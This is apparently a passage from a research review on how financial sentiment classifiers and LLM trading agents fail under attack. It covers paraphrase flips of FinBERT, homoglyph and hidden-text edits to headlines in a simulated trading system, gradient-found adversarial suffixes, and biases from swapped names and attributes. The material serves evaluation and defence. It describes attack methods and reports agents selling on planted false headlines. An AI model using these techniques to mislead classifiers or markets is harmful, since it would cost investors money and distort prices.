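Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, using the 190 full-agreement PhraseBank sentences that FinBERT labels correctly. FinBERT's embedding has 768 numbers and the reference model's has 384, but *A* and *B* are the same size because each has one row and one column for each coordinate of *u*.

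They estimated the Jacobians in two ways. In the soft-token version, they replaced each word piece with a mixture of all 30,522 pieces in the vocabulary, with 99.994% of the weight on the original piece. They then calculated how both embeddings changed as the mixtures shifted in 32 random directions. This method needs no paraphrases, but a random shift may not correspond to any rewording a person could write.

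The other version uses real paraphrases from the GPT-4o generator of Leippold and Can Türetken. Each column of J_M is the difference between FinBERT's embeddings of one paraphrase and of the original sentence, and J_P contains the same differences for the reference model. *u* has one coordinate per paraphrase, and the median sentence has 35 paraphrases. This version worked for 185 of the 190 sentences. Setting *u* = (1, 0, 0, ...) represents the first paraphrase, while (0.5, −0.5, 0, ...) represents half the first difference minus half the second, which may not match any sentence.

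If the reference model does not respond at all to some direction, *B* has no inverse and the formulas fail. To prevent this, the researchers added a small constant to the diagonal of *B*. The reported values then depend slightly on the coordinates, but they stayed stable when the constant was changed by a factor of 100.

In both versions, Σ_w was smaller than λ* for every sentence. The inequality is a theorem, so this result checks the program rather than the theory. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), a study of image classifiers, also warns about testing a bound that is already proved.

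λ* was typically about 112 times Σ_w in the soft-token version and 30 times in the paraphrase version. These are ratios of squared distances, so the embedding can move roughly 11 and 5 times as far, respectively, in its most sensitive direction as towards the boundary. An attacker with FinBERT's weights would therefore probably do better to rank paraphrases by their movement along *w* than by their total movement, the measure Leippold and Can Türetken's attack uses.

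### How well the adjusted margin predicts flips

For each of the 185 sentences, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recorded FinBERT's label for every paraphrase and the distance of the nearest one that changed the label. They then measured how well Z_w separated the sentences that flipped from those that did not. For flips within the median paraphrase distance, the AUC (area under the curve) was 0.91. If a tester picks at random one sentence that flips and one that does not, there is a 91% chance that the one that flips has the lower Z_w, compared with 50% for guessing.

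The rank correlation between Z_w and the distance to the nearest flip was 0.58. Z_w was below the measured distance for every sentence, so it is useful for ranking sentences by fragility but not for estimating that distance.

The figure of 0.91 overstates how well Z_w would predict flips in practice, because Z_w was calculated from the same paraphrases whose flips it predicts. A tester who already has FinBERT's embeddings of all 35 paraphrases can get their labels by running one more layer, and so has no need to predict the flips. A fairer test would calculate Z_w from half of the paraphrases and predict flips among the other half, or use the soft-token version, which needs no paraphrases.

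The correlation of 0.58 is also hard to interpret because it is unclear which sentences it includes. The paper says it covers 184 sentences that flip, but also reports that all the available paraphrases together flip only 39% of the sentences, which would be about 72. The paper does not explain the difference.

### The plain margin as a rival predictor

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also don't report how well the ordinary margin γ predicts the same flips. That comparison matters because γ can be computed from one run of the classifier, without paraphrases or a reference model.

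The margin should do well because a small gap between the two highest scores can be closed by a small change in the scores. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* proves that an edit can flip a label only if the gap before the edit was at most √2 times the length of the change in the scores. The proof needs no assumption about the classifier. The smallest change that closes the gap lowers the highest score and raises the second-highest by the same amount. If the scores for positive and neutral are 2.0 and 1.6, this means lowering the first by 0.2 and raising the second by 0.2, a change of length 0.28.

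Experiments on other tasks give similar results. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used the uncertainty of a single answer to predict which yes-or-no answers about chest X-rays would flip when someone reworded the question. With only two possible answers, ranking by this uncertainty is the same as ranking by the margin. On 861 questions, the AUC was 0.82 for a fine-tuned MedGemma-4B and 0.83 for LLaVA-RAD-7B.

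Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, found the same pattern with typing errors and missing accents or apostrophes in French text. They tested six Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on seven tasks, including rating product reviews. They sorted the models' correct answers into four groups by the difference in probability between the two most likely answers. In all six models, the group with the smallest difference had the highest share of answers that became wrong.

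The margin may therefore account for much of the 0.91. We cannot tell how much by comparing 0.82 with 0.91, because the two figures come from different tasks and Z_w had an advantage, since it was built from the test paraphrases. A tester could find out by calculating the AUC of γ and of Z_w on the same FinBERT sentences. If the two were close, the matrices would add little to screening, though they would still help to explain why two sentences with equal margins behave differently.

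A poor classifier can also have a high AUC for predicting flips. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA-RAD-7B answered "yes" to almost 90% of Sadanandan and Behzadan's questions, yet its AUC was 0.95. It seldom changed its answer, and the few it changed were those it was least certain about. The AUC therefore needs to be reported with the flip rate and the accuracy.

### Why real paraphrases flip fewer labels than the linear model allows

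At the largest budgets in the paraphrase version, the linear model allows a flip for about 97% of sentences. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari compared this with what a search through the paraphrases finds:

| Paraphrases searched per sentence | Sentences whose label flips |
|---|---|
| 4 | about 11% |
| 25 | about 31% |
| All available, usually about 35 | about 39% |
| Linear model, any combination of movements | about 97% |

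Part of the gap arises because the paraphrases cover few of the possible directions. For each sentence, the researchers took the direction that reaches the boundary with the smallest change and measured the longest stretch along it with no paraphrase. For the median sentence, this empty stretch took up the whole budget until η reached about 0.35, and about 83% of it after that. The linear attacker can move directly along this direction, but GPT-4o wrote almost no paraphrases that lie along it.

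Testing more paraphrases would help very slowly. In the linear model, a failed search rules out a flip within a budget of η − 2δ if every point in a slightly smaller region around the original sentence lies within a distance δ of some candidate. If δ is a third of η, this guarantee covers only a third of the original budget, and in 35 dimensions it requires at least 2³⁵ candidates, or about 34 billion, per sentence.

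A search along the most dangerous direction needs far fewer candidates. Ten spaced evenly along it would achieve at least 90% of the worst possible movement. But the direction is a list of numbers, and the theory provides no way to write a natural sentence that lies at a chosen point on it.

The rest of the gap comes from the linear model, which predicts too many flips. In the soft-token version, FinBERT's actual movement matched the linear prediction up to a budget of about 0.03 and then fell short of it, because a mixture of word pieces can move an embedding only a limited distance. The nearest real paraphrases are at about 0.25, about eight times that budget. This comparison is approximate, because the check put only 42% of the weight on each original piece. With the usual 99.994%, the linear prediction failed at budgets too small to study.

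These results do not show how much of the gap each cause explains, so the 97% is not an estimate of how many sentences a determined writer could flip. If the paraphrases that flip the label preserve the original sentences' meaning, that share is at least 39% for these sentences and could be much higher. Testing several hundred varied paraphrases of each sentence would show whether the 39% keeps rising.

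### What a failed search can establish

A paraphrase that keeps a sentence's meaning but changes FinBERT's label proves a weakness in the classifier, whether or not the theory predicted the change. A failed search shows only that none of the tested paraphrases did this.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a "negative goal", since proving it means showing that no attack works. Random testing is a poor way to show this. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly.

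A tester can still estimate how often a particular search procedure will find flips. Suppose the tester draws 100 sentences at random, searches 25 paraphrases of each and finds no flips. With 95% confidence, the same procedure would find a flip in at most 3% of all such sentences, since 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03. A fund could reasonably use that figure to describe its exposure to an attacker who uses the same generator and number of attempts, but not to an attacker who has a better generator or uses FinBERT's score on each attempt to write the next paraphrase.

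A tester with limited time can use Z_w or the plain margin to decide where to search hardest. Making 100 attempts on each sentence in the most fragile fifth will probably find more weaknesses than making 20 on every sentence. The flip rate from such a search doesn't estimate the flip rate for the whole dataset, which the tester should measure separately on a random sample.

### General bounds and access to the model

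Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove upper limits on the share of sentences that an attacker can flip. For one of these limits, they choose a cutoff Λ so that λ* is above Λ for only 10% of sentences. Within the linear model, the share that can flip is then at most 10% plus the share of sentences whose margin is below η√Λ.

On FinBERT, this limit reaches 100% at a budget barely above zero because λ* is much larger than Σ_w. A tighter version that uses Σ_w reaches 100% by a budget of about 0.2. The nearest paraphrases are at a distance of 0.25, so neither limit rules out anything for real paraphrases.

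Further bounds apply when a developer retrains the final layer and measures its fragility on the same sentences. The possible error in the measured share of sentences with Z_w below a given budget is a constant times the square root of an expression that grows with the length of the embedding and shrinks with the number of sentences. With FinBERT's 768 numbers and 190 sentences, the square root is about 5, while the share cannot exceed 1. Even if the constant were 1, limiting the error to 10 percentage points would take more than a million sentences. A developer would do better to measure fragility on fresh sentences, because the final layer is then fixed beforehand and a simpler theorem applies. Under that theorem, 190 sentences are enough to estimate the share to within 10 points for any given budget.

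That estimate still describes the linear model, and it depends on how the tester builds the matrices. At the largest budgets, the estimated share was 76% with the soft-token version and 97% with the paraphrase version. The difference is about as large as the two error margins combined, so a tester who reports such a share should say which version produced it.

The researchers tried these methods only on FinBERT. FinGPT also has public weights and a linear last layer, so a tester could calculate Z_w for the choice between the words "positive" and "neutral", but the result might look quite different in a model with thousands of numbers in each embedding. A tester can't calculate Z_w for a commercial prompted model, but can still rank sentences by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels if the provider returns them. If the provider returns only a label, the tester has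 to search for paraphrases that change it.

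## Altered headlines and their cost to a trading system

Unlike a paraphrase, some edits change the text a classifier receives without changing how the headline looks on screen. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) tested two such edits on a complete simulated trading system and measured the financial losses as well as the labelling errors.

### Two edits that readers cannot see

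A computer stores each letter as a number, and letters from different alphabets can look alike but have different numbers. If someone replaces letters in a company's name with look-alikes, a reader still sees the name, but the model receives unfamiliar word pieces and may not recognise the company. The trading system then can't match the headline to a share, even though the headline's sentiment has hardly changed.

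The other edit adds hidden text. A web page can contain words that the browser does not display, and a program that collects the page's raw contents may pass them on with the headline. Rizvani and colleagues added the same short hidden phrase about bad company news to every headline they attacked. The phrase causes an error in the sentiment step, but a person who saw it might also label the text negative, so the fault lies as much with the program that collected the text as with the classifier.

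An attacker needs some control over the headline to do either. An editor at the publisher would have that control, as would someone who intercepts the news on its way to the trading system. Rizvani and colleagues think tampering inside a large data vendor is unlikely. They edited the headlines after downloading them from the vendor Refinitiv, so they assumed that such edits would reach the model. Of the four common programs for collecting web text that they checked, three kept hidden text and none converted look-alike letters to ordinary ones, though a trading firm can add its own cleaning step.

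### From headline to order

The system makes at most one decision per company per day:

1. A language model matches each headline to one of ten large US companies, including Nvidia, Tesla and JPMorgan, or to none of them.
2. FinBERT scores the headline's sentiment from −1 to 1. The system averages the scores for each company and day, then averages the last seven days.
3. An LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, forecasts the next day's share price from 50 days of prices and trading volumes.
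4. The system combines the forecast percentage change in price, Δ, with the seven-day sentiment, *s*, as *w*₁Δ + *w*₂*s*. The two weights add up to 1.
5. If the combined score is above a threshold, the system buys. If it is below minus the threshold, the system sells short, and otherwise it holds cash. Each position takes the same share of the capital, and the order goes through at the next morning's opening price.

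Rizvani and colleagues simulated this system from February 2024 to April 2025, starting with $1 million and including trading costs. It returned 19.22% without an attack, while a version that used only the price forecast returned 7.9%.

It is unclear which model did the matching. The researchers report a matching accuracy for FinBERT, but FinBERT returns only three sentiment scores and cannot follow an instruction to name a company.

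### When a wrong label changes an order

On 1 August 2024 the system received nine headlines about Nvidia. The hidden phrase lowered their average score from 0.50 to −0.89 and changed seven of the scores from positive to negative. The seven-day average reduces this change to about 0.20, but the false score stays in the average for a week.

Whether a fall of 0.20 matters depends on the weights and the threshold, which Rizvani and colleagues tuned but do not report. Suppose the weights are 0.98 for the price forecast and 0.02 for sentiment, the forecast is a rise of 1%, and the seven-day sentiment is 0.50. The combined score is

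0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.0198.

If hidden text lowers the sentiment to 0.30, the score falls to 0.0158. Because the size of an order does not depend on the score, a system with a threshold of 0.015 still places the same order and loses nothing to the attack, while a system with a threshold of 0.017 buys nothing. A fund that sized its orders in proportion to the score would buy a fifth less in both cases.

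So the same wrong labels can leave an order unchanged or cancel it. The cost of a cancelled order depends on how the share price moves afterwards, which is unrelated to the classifier, and the error saves money if the price falls.

### Results over 14 months

In each trial, Rizvani and colleagues altered one company's headlines on one day, left everything else unchanged and replayed the 14 months. They repeated this for every company and every day with at least one headline. The changes in return are in percentage points.

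| | Look-alike letters | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on headlines | 99.1% not matched to the company | 65.6% reversed in polarity |
| Mean change in cumulative return | −3.67 | −3.18 |
| Mean change when the company was Nvidia | −1.7 | −3.2 |
| Largest loss (Tesla, 28 February 2024) | −17.7 | −17.7 |
| Largest gain (Nvidia, 29 February 2024) | +4.58 | Not reported |

After the attack, 5,957 of 6,012 headlines (99.1%) went unmatched, but some of these would have gone unmatched anyway. The attack lowered matching accuracy from 90.0% to 0.9%, breaking about 99% of the matches that had been correct.

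The 65.6% figure probably understates the effect of hidden text. It includes only changes between positive and negative, so a headline that was already negative cannot add to it. On average, the hidden phrase lowered the score by 1.03, half the scale.

In the worst case, the return fell from 19.2% to about 1.5%. These returns cover the whole 14 months, although the paper's abstract describes the drop as a loss of annual return. The system still made a profit, so its owner might not have noticed anything wrong.

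The attack on Nvidia one day later raised the return, but gains were a small part of the total. For look-alike letters, the mean change was −3.67 points and the mean absolute change was 4.46. Losses therefore contributed about 4.1 points per trial and gains about 0.4.

Strangely, look-alike letters cost more than hidden text. On 1 August, the eight Nvidia headlines that the system had matched averaged 0.45. If a day without matched headlines counts as zero, losing them lowers the seven-day average by only 0.06, compared with 0.20 for hidden text. A threshold should have absorbed many of the smaller changes, yet look-alike letters changed a trading decision on every attacked day. The system may treat a day without headlines differently, but Rizvani and colleagues do not give the rule.

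### How one day can change a 14-month return

One cancelled order affects later ones. If the system does not buy Tesla, it has more cash for other shares, and the size of every later position changes slightly because it is a fixed fraction of a different total. The missed trade alone is unlikely to explain the worst case. If each position took a tenth of the capital, Tesla's price would have had to rise by 177% during the holding period to account for the whole loss. Either the positions were much larger than a tenth or most of the loss came from later trades.

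The average loss is also suspiciously large. Adding sentiment for all ten companies over the whole period raised the return by 11.3 points. Losing it for one company on one day lowered the return by an average of 3.67 points, about a third as much. One day's headlines about one company can hardly hold a third of the value of 14 months of news. Perhaps the trades in the clean run happened to be lucky, and almost any change to them would have lowered the return.

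The experiment needs a control to show how much of the loss the attack caused. The researchers could delete a random headline or delay a random order by a day, then measure how much the return changes. If these random changes also lowered the return by about three points, most of the measured loss would have little to do with the attack.

The thousands of trials all replay the same 14 months of prices, so they show how the result varies with the company and day attacked, but not how it would vary in another market. The market matters because missing a purchase usually costs money when prices are rising and saves money when they are falling. The largest loss and the largest gain both came from attacks in the first month, whose effects had more than a year to grow, so the average depends partly on how long the simulation runs. A better test would cover several periods, including falling markets,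 and measure the return over a fixed time after each attack.

A single false item had much smaller effects in another simulation. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, ran a trading agent based on GPT-4o-mini on six stocks over two months, with $10,000 of capital and $10,000 of credit. One positive false item raised the final value of the account by an average of $30, and one negative false item raised it by $125. Wang and Saxena conclude that market noise dominates the result of a single forced trade. Their account traded one stock at a time, so a missed order could not affect the agent's purchases of other stocks. This may explain part of the difference from Rizvani and colleagues' results.

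When Wang and Saxena repeated the false items throughout the period, the attacker controlled the direction of the trades but not whether they made money. False good news raised the final value by $1,309 on average, and false bad news lowered it by $309. More than half of the total gain from the false good news came from one stock, the memory-chip maker Micron.

### Other models in the same trading system

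Rizvani and colleagues replaced FinBERT with nine other models, which they tested in July and August 2025. The table shows seven of them alongside FinBERT. Its last two columns give the mean absolute change in return, in percentage points.

| Model | Return without attack | Headlines matched, before and after look-alike letters | Polarity reversed by hidden text | Change in return, look-alike letters | Change in return, hidden text |
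|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 90.0% → 0.9% | 65.6% | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| FinGPT | 17.0% | 93.2% → 12.8% | 84.0% | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 90.9% → 11.2% | 85.0% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2% | 91.3% → 12.1% | 86.0% | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 94.9% → 36.0% | 45.0% | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 94.5% → 50.0% | 43.0% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| o3 Pro | 16.5% | 95.0% → 46.4% | 86.4% | 2.2 | 2.4 |
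| o3 | 16.8% | 96.7% → 88.4% | 40.0% | 0.5 | 0.7 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was by far the best at matching altered company names. Rizvani and colleagues report that it recognised the foreign letters and restored the name. o3 Pro and GPT-5 also reason before answering but matched only about half of the altered headlines, so reasoning alone doesn't explain o3's result.

Hidden text reversed 40% of o3's labels, the lowest rate among the models tested, and o3 also had the smallest change in return. GPT-5's rate was similar, at 43%, but its return changed three times as much as o3's. Among the models other than o3, the reversal rate was only a rough guide to the change in return. o3 Pro's rate was 86%, nearly twice GPT-4o's, yet its return changed slightly less than GPT-4o's.

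Another reason to distrust the simulated losses for these models is that, for all nine, the share of days on which look-alike letters affected the trading system equals the fall in matching accuracy to one decimal place. For example, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 44.5 points, and the attack affected 44.5% of days. There is no reason to expect a share of days to equal a share of headlines, because some days have many headlines and the threshold absorbs some errors. The daily figures may have come from the accuracy results rather than the simulated trades, so the accuracy figures are safer evidence of how the attack transfers.

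Rizvani and colleagues point out that the finance-tuned models earned the most without an attack, while o3 lost the least under one. FinBERT's 2.4-point lead over o3 without an attack is too small to rank the models from a single simulation. The clean returns of all ten models differ by only 4.3 points, about as much as FinBERT's return changed when one company's headlines failed on one day. If their figures for look-alike letters are taken at face value, FinBERT loses about 3.2 points more than o3 under attack. Given its 2.4-point lead, FinBERT would then be the better choice unless the fund thought an attack during the 14 months was at least 75% likely.

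### The practitioners' survey

In September 2025, Rizvani and colleagues invited 83 people working in financial technology to answer a questionnaire, and 27 did. Twelve respondents worked in asset management and eight at hedge funds. Nineteen said it was at least somewhat common in their industry to use AI or language models for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading.

Fifteen survey respondents considered it somewhat realistic that manipulated news could mislead a model and cause a wrong trade, and nine considered it very realistic. The question covered any manipulated or malicious news, so these answers do not show that respondents expect invisible edits. Sixteen said that data providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare the news for their models, which makes the attack harder because the attacker would have to get the edit past the provider. The survey supports the design of the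 trading system more strongly than the likelihood of the attack.

### Adding visible text

An attacker who cannot edit a headline may still be able to add text next to it. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022), the attacker posts a quote tweet with replaced words. When a stock-prediction model processes it along with the genuine tweets, the forecast changes from a rise to a fall. The model predicts directly from tweets, without a separate sentiment label, so the error appears in the forecast.

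Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to sentiment classifiers. Their method uses the target model's gradients to find word pieces that push the model towards a wrong answer when added to the end of the original text. To make the search possible, it treats each piece as a mixture of the whole vocabulary, then gradually narrows the mixture to one piece. The result may be gibberish, so a second language model rewrites it as fluent text.

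The attack succeeded on 91.7% to 93.3% of Financial PhraseBank sentences against FinBERT, depending on the original label, and on 89.2% to 91.2% against FinGPT. Its highest success rate, 93.4%, was against FinBERT on positive tweets. For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran TextFooler, the synonym attack, which succeeded on less than 8% of PhraseBank sentences against FinBERT. Jin and colleagues had found TextFooler very effective against BERT on film reviews, so Liu and colleagues may have used a much weaker version.

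The paper calls the attack semantics-preserving, but adding a fluent statement can change the text's meaning. If the attack adds a favourable sentence about future sales to a report of falling earnings, a human annotator might also change the label. The success rate therefore needs the same blind human check as that of a paraphrase attack.

Liu and colleagues also attacked financial agents, which combine a language model with data and tools. The attack reduced the accuracy of one agent, FinRobot running on Qwen3-8B, from 89.4% to 36.2%. They call this 53.2-point difference an attack success rate, but it measures a fall in accuracy and is not comparable with the 93.4%. In both experiments, the classification or prediction step failed. The researchers measured only the accuracy of the answers, so there is no way to tell how much money the errors would have cost.

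### Acting on false news

Many trading agents read the news and choose their orders without calculating a sentiment score. When a headline reports an invented crisis, such an agent errs by trading on the report without checking it. This differs from a classification error, because "negative" is the right label for the headline.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of agent on one October of US share prices, with $5,000 in starting capital and no trading costs. One agent, which chose when to look up prices and news, returned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with real news and 5.26% after the researchers added false reports of crises and breakthroughs. The decision step failed because the agent placed large bets on events that had not happened. The false reports did not cause the agent to concentrate on a few shares, since its largest holding averaged 26% of the portfolio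 without news, 43% with real news and 41% with false news.

The other agent followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. It returned 5.83% with the false news, which Yan and colleagues take as a sign of partial protection. They do not report its return without the false news in the same comparison, but in their other experiments it returned only 0.91% and 0.99% without an attack. The false news is very unlikely to have increased its return sixfold, so the set-ups probably differed. The agent also invested cautiously, with 27% of its money in shares on average and never more than 19% in one company. This limits the damage from any bad decision, even if the agent treats every false report as true.

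A further experiment shows why return alone is a poor measure of failure. Yan and colleagues made the first agent act as if it did not own a share it had already bought. It kept buying more, and its return rose from 7.81% to 9.83% because the price went up.

A September 2026 test gives a clearer view of how recent models make trading decisions. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) told GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash that they held 300 shares, and showed them recent prices. Half of the cases also included an unsourced headline that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. Luna sold in 77% of the cases with the headline and the other two models sold in all of them, with each sale covering all or nearly all of the shares. Without the headline, Luna never traded, while the others sometimes sold after the price had fallen.

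A sentiment classifier would be right to label that headline negative, so this too is a failure of the decision step. Selling is not necessarily a bad decision, since such reports are sometimes true and selling early can then save money. The models could only buy, sell or hold, and could not look for a second source. The test shows that they rarely chose to wait, but it does not show what they would do with a search tool.

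Luna traded more cautiously on some real hoaxes. Wang and Saxena replayed the false 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, and its stated reason was usually that the news needed confirmation, while DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold. All three models sold every time on a fake press release from 2000 about the technology company Emulex. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the 2013 tweet named Barack Obama and in 96% when it said "the President" instead. The lower figure probably reflects memory of a famous hoax more than good judgement.

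Misreading the news does not always change a system's trades. In their October study, Wang and Saxena had three analyst models report to a fourth, which combined their views for a trader model. False claims appeared in the analysts' or the combining model's output in every run, but they changed only 9% of the trader's actions, compared with 75% for a single model. When the analysts debated one another instead, false claims changed 74% of actions.

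Many agents acting together can also make one error much larger. In the September study, Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which the false headline alone lowered the price by 0.1%. When 400 agents traded as the three models had, they sold their whole positions within four minutes, which lowered the price by about 9.6%. Capping each agent's position and halting its trading after a 3% loss reduced the fall to 3.6%. A rule that sold the shares at the same loss made the fall worse, because each sale pushed the price down and triggered more sales. Under that rule, the share lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 simulated shocks.

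## Changing names and personal attributes in the sentence

Paraphrasing keeps every fact in a sentence, but another kind of invariance test changes a fact that should not affect the label. If a classifier labels "The chairman said he was confident about next year" positive, it should give the same label when "he" becomes "she". The test is valid only if the changed detail is irrelevant to the label, which is fairly easy to judge for a pronoun and much harder for a company's name.

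### Gender, ethnicity and physical description

In *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models*, Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) ran this test on five finance-tuned models. They took 16,969 sentences from 15 years of US financial news and statements and used a program called HInter to swap words from a dictionary. The dictionary covers gender ("he" and "she"), race, including nationality ("American" and "Chinese"), and the body ("man" and "autistic man"). This produced 125,161 pairs, each with an original and an altered sentence.

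| Model | Labels changed, one attribute | Labels changed, two attributes | "Hidden" share of two-attribute failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinGPT | 6.05% | 5.97% | 31.29% |
| FinMA | 3.99% | 3.23% | 4.05% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.60% | 0.75% | 29.95% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.60% | 0.75% | 29.95% |
| FinBERT | 0.58% | 0.75% | 30.34% |

The three classifiers with 110 million parameters or fewer were more stable here than FinGPT and FinMA, which have seven billion each.

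The DeBERTa-v3 and DistilRoBERTa results are identical for every attribute, and the paper reports that the two models failed on exactly the same pairs. Two networks with different designs are very unlikely to do that, so the researchers may have recorded one model's output twice.

Single changes to words about the body flipped 9.23% of FinMA's labels, the highest rate of the three attributes, compared with 2.77% for gender. FinGPT's rate was between 5.4% and 6.1% for all three. This even rate suggests that FinGPT reacts to almost any edit, whatever the new word means. A control edit, such as changing "Monday" to "Tuesday", would help settle this. If it also flipped 6% of FinGPT's labels, the failures would have little to do with gender or race.

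The paper also does not report which way the labels flipped. A classifier biased against women would move towards negative more often than towards positive when "he" becomes "she". Without that comparison, 6.05% measures instability, and we cannot tell whether any group gets worse labels.

### Failures that need two changes

HInter can also change two attributes at once, turning "He leads the American firm to success" into "She leads the Asian firm to success". A failure is hidden if changing both attributes flips the label but changing either one alone does not. Suppose the positive score is 1.0 above the neutral score, and "She" reduces that gap by 0.6 and "Asian" by 0.7. Either edit alone leaves the label positive, but if their effects add, making both edits changes it to neutral.

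The last column of the table is a share of the failures in the column before it. FinBERT's 30% of 0.75% is about 0.2% of the two-attribute pairs, while FinGPT's 31% of 5.97% is about 1.9%. For FinMA, single changes already reveal about 96% of the sentences that fail under a double change, so testing double changes finds few additional failures.

### Letting a small model choose the tests

Failures are rare, so most of the computing time in such a test goes on pairs that reveal nothing. Hadj Kacem and colleagues tried using DistilRoBERTa, which has 82 million parameters, to decide which pairs to give the larger models first:

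1. Run DistilRoBERTa on both sentences of every pair.
2. Measure how far its three probabilities moved, using the Jensen-Shannon distance.
3. Sort the pairs from the largest movement to the smallest.
4. Run the large model from the top of the list.

A word that shifts DistilRoBERTa's probabilities only slightly, without changing its label, may still change FinMA's label. The first 20% of the list contained 73% of FinMA's failures, and the first 40% contained 90%. If about 4% of all pairs fail, roughly one in seven fails in the first 20% of the list and one in 74 in the rest.

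The same list was useless for FinGPT, where testing the first 40% of the pairs found fewer failures than testing as many in random order would have. FinGPT's probabilities tended to change less on the pairs where FinMA failed, although both models are the same size and are based on Llama-2. A tester can't know beforehand whether the list will help with a new model, and should first run the model on a random sample of pairs to see whether the failures cluster near the top of the list.

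### Substitutions that change the news

Some of the swaps in HInter's dictionary change what an investor would conclude. One entry replaces "CEO" with "Assistant". "The CEO resigned after the audit" is bad news for a shareholder, but an assistant's resignation matters little. Replacing "American" with "Chinese" changes the conclusion in "The new tariffs will hit American exporters", but not in a sentence about a manager's background. The dictionary also contains "Black" and "White", and a program that ignores context could turn "Black Friday sales" into "White Friday sales".

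Nationalities matter most because there are so many of them. Judging from the rates for each attribute, about three-fifths of the single changes were to words in the race group.

Hadj Kacem and colleagues report no human check of the altered sentences. When failures are this rare, a few bad swaps can account for much of the total, so most of the answers counted in FinBERT's 0.58% failure rate may be reasonable, or none may be. Reading FinBERT's failures would show which, and there are only several hundred.

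A tester can also filter the sentences before swapping names. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) swaps politicians' names, but first drops every sentence that mentions a specific event, a unique office, or a relationship too particular to transfer to another person. For financial text, the same rules would exclude most sentences about tariffs, sanctions and changes of chief executive, and keep those in which a spokesperson merely comments on the results.

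### When a company's name changes the score

Whether a company's name should affect the classifier's output depends on what the label means. The PhraseBank annotators had to rely on the sentence alone, so by their definition the classifier fails if changing the name changes the predicted label. A fund that wants to know how the news will move the share price may reasonably want the classifier to use information about the firm from its training.

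Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, prompted seven models to score passages from Japanese earnings reports from 1 (bad) to 5 (good). Each model scored about 10,000 passages twice, once with the company named in the instruction and once with the name left out. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

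| Model | Score changed | Higher with the name | Lower with the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 32.6% | 15.7% | 16.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 19.3% | 3.0% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.3% | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0% | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.5% | 7.3% | 4.2% |

Nearly all the changes were by one point. The seventh model, Qwen2-7B, changed only 2.8% of its scores, but it gave a usable pair of scores for fewer than 1,900 passages.

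GPT-3.5's scores changed most often, with increases and decreases almost cancelling out. Claude 3 Haiku's scores changed far less often, but more than five in six changes were decreases, which looks much more like a systematic effect of naming the company.

Which companies benefit also depends on the model. With Claude 3 Haiku, the firms whose scores rose were larger on average than those whose scores fell, and with GPT-3.5 they were smaller. (The paper's text describes GPT-3.5 as harsher on small companies, but its figures indicate the opposite.) Newer models seem more consistent with each other, at least in a related task. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) found that most of the models it tested, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, favoured larger companies when analysing investments.

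The experiment by Nakagawa and colleagues does not isolate the effect of the company's name. Their sample passage, from Nissan's accounts, mentions "the Nissan Group", so removing the name from the instruction did not always hide the company. They also report no repeat runs with an unchanged instruction, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

He ran a cleaner test on 541,008 earnings headlines, replacing each firm's name with that of a similarly sized firm in the same industry, or deleting it. This moved the return forecasts by about 0.6 standard deviations with RoBERTa embeddings and 0.75 with Llama-2. Multiplying or dividing the reported earnings by ten moved them by only about 0.3 with RoBERTa and 0.15 with Llama-2. A forecast can reasonably depend on the firm, but a sentiment label that changed more with the name than with a tenfold change in earnings would be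 hard to defend.

### Look-ahead bias and the distraction effect

A model that recognizes a company's name may also draw on training data about what happened after the news. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, give the example of a July 2020 headline about Kodak winning a loan to make drug ingredients. A model classified the news as good with full confidence, and the share price rose 318% the next day. Its answer would be the same whether it inferred that a loan helps the company or recalled the widely reported jump.

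*Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) separates two effects of what a model has already learned about a company. Look-ahead bias comes from training data that shows what happened after the news, and it makes a test on old headlines look better than real trading would. The distraction effect comes from everything else the model has learned about the company. For example, if GPT-3.5 has learned that Google generally did well in 2019, it may label a neutral notice of Google's earnings date as good news. Distraction can help or hurt, and it remains even when the headlines are newer than the training data.

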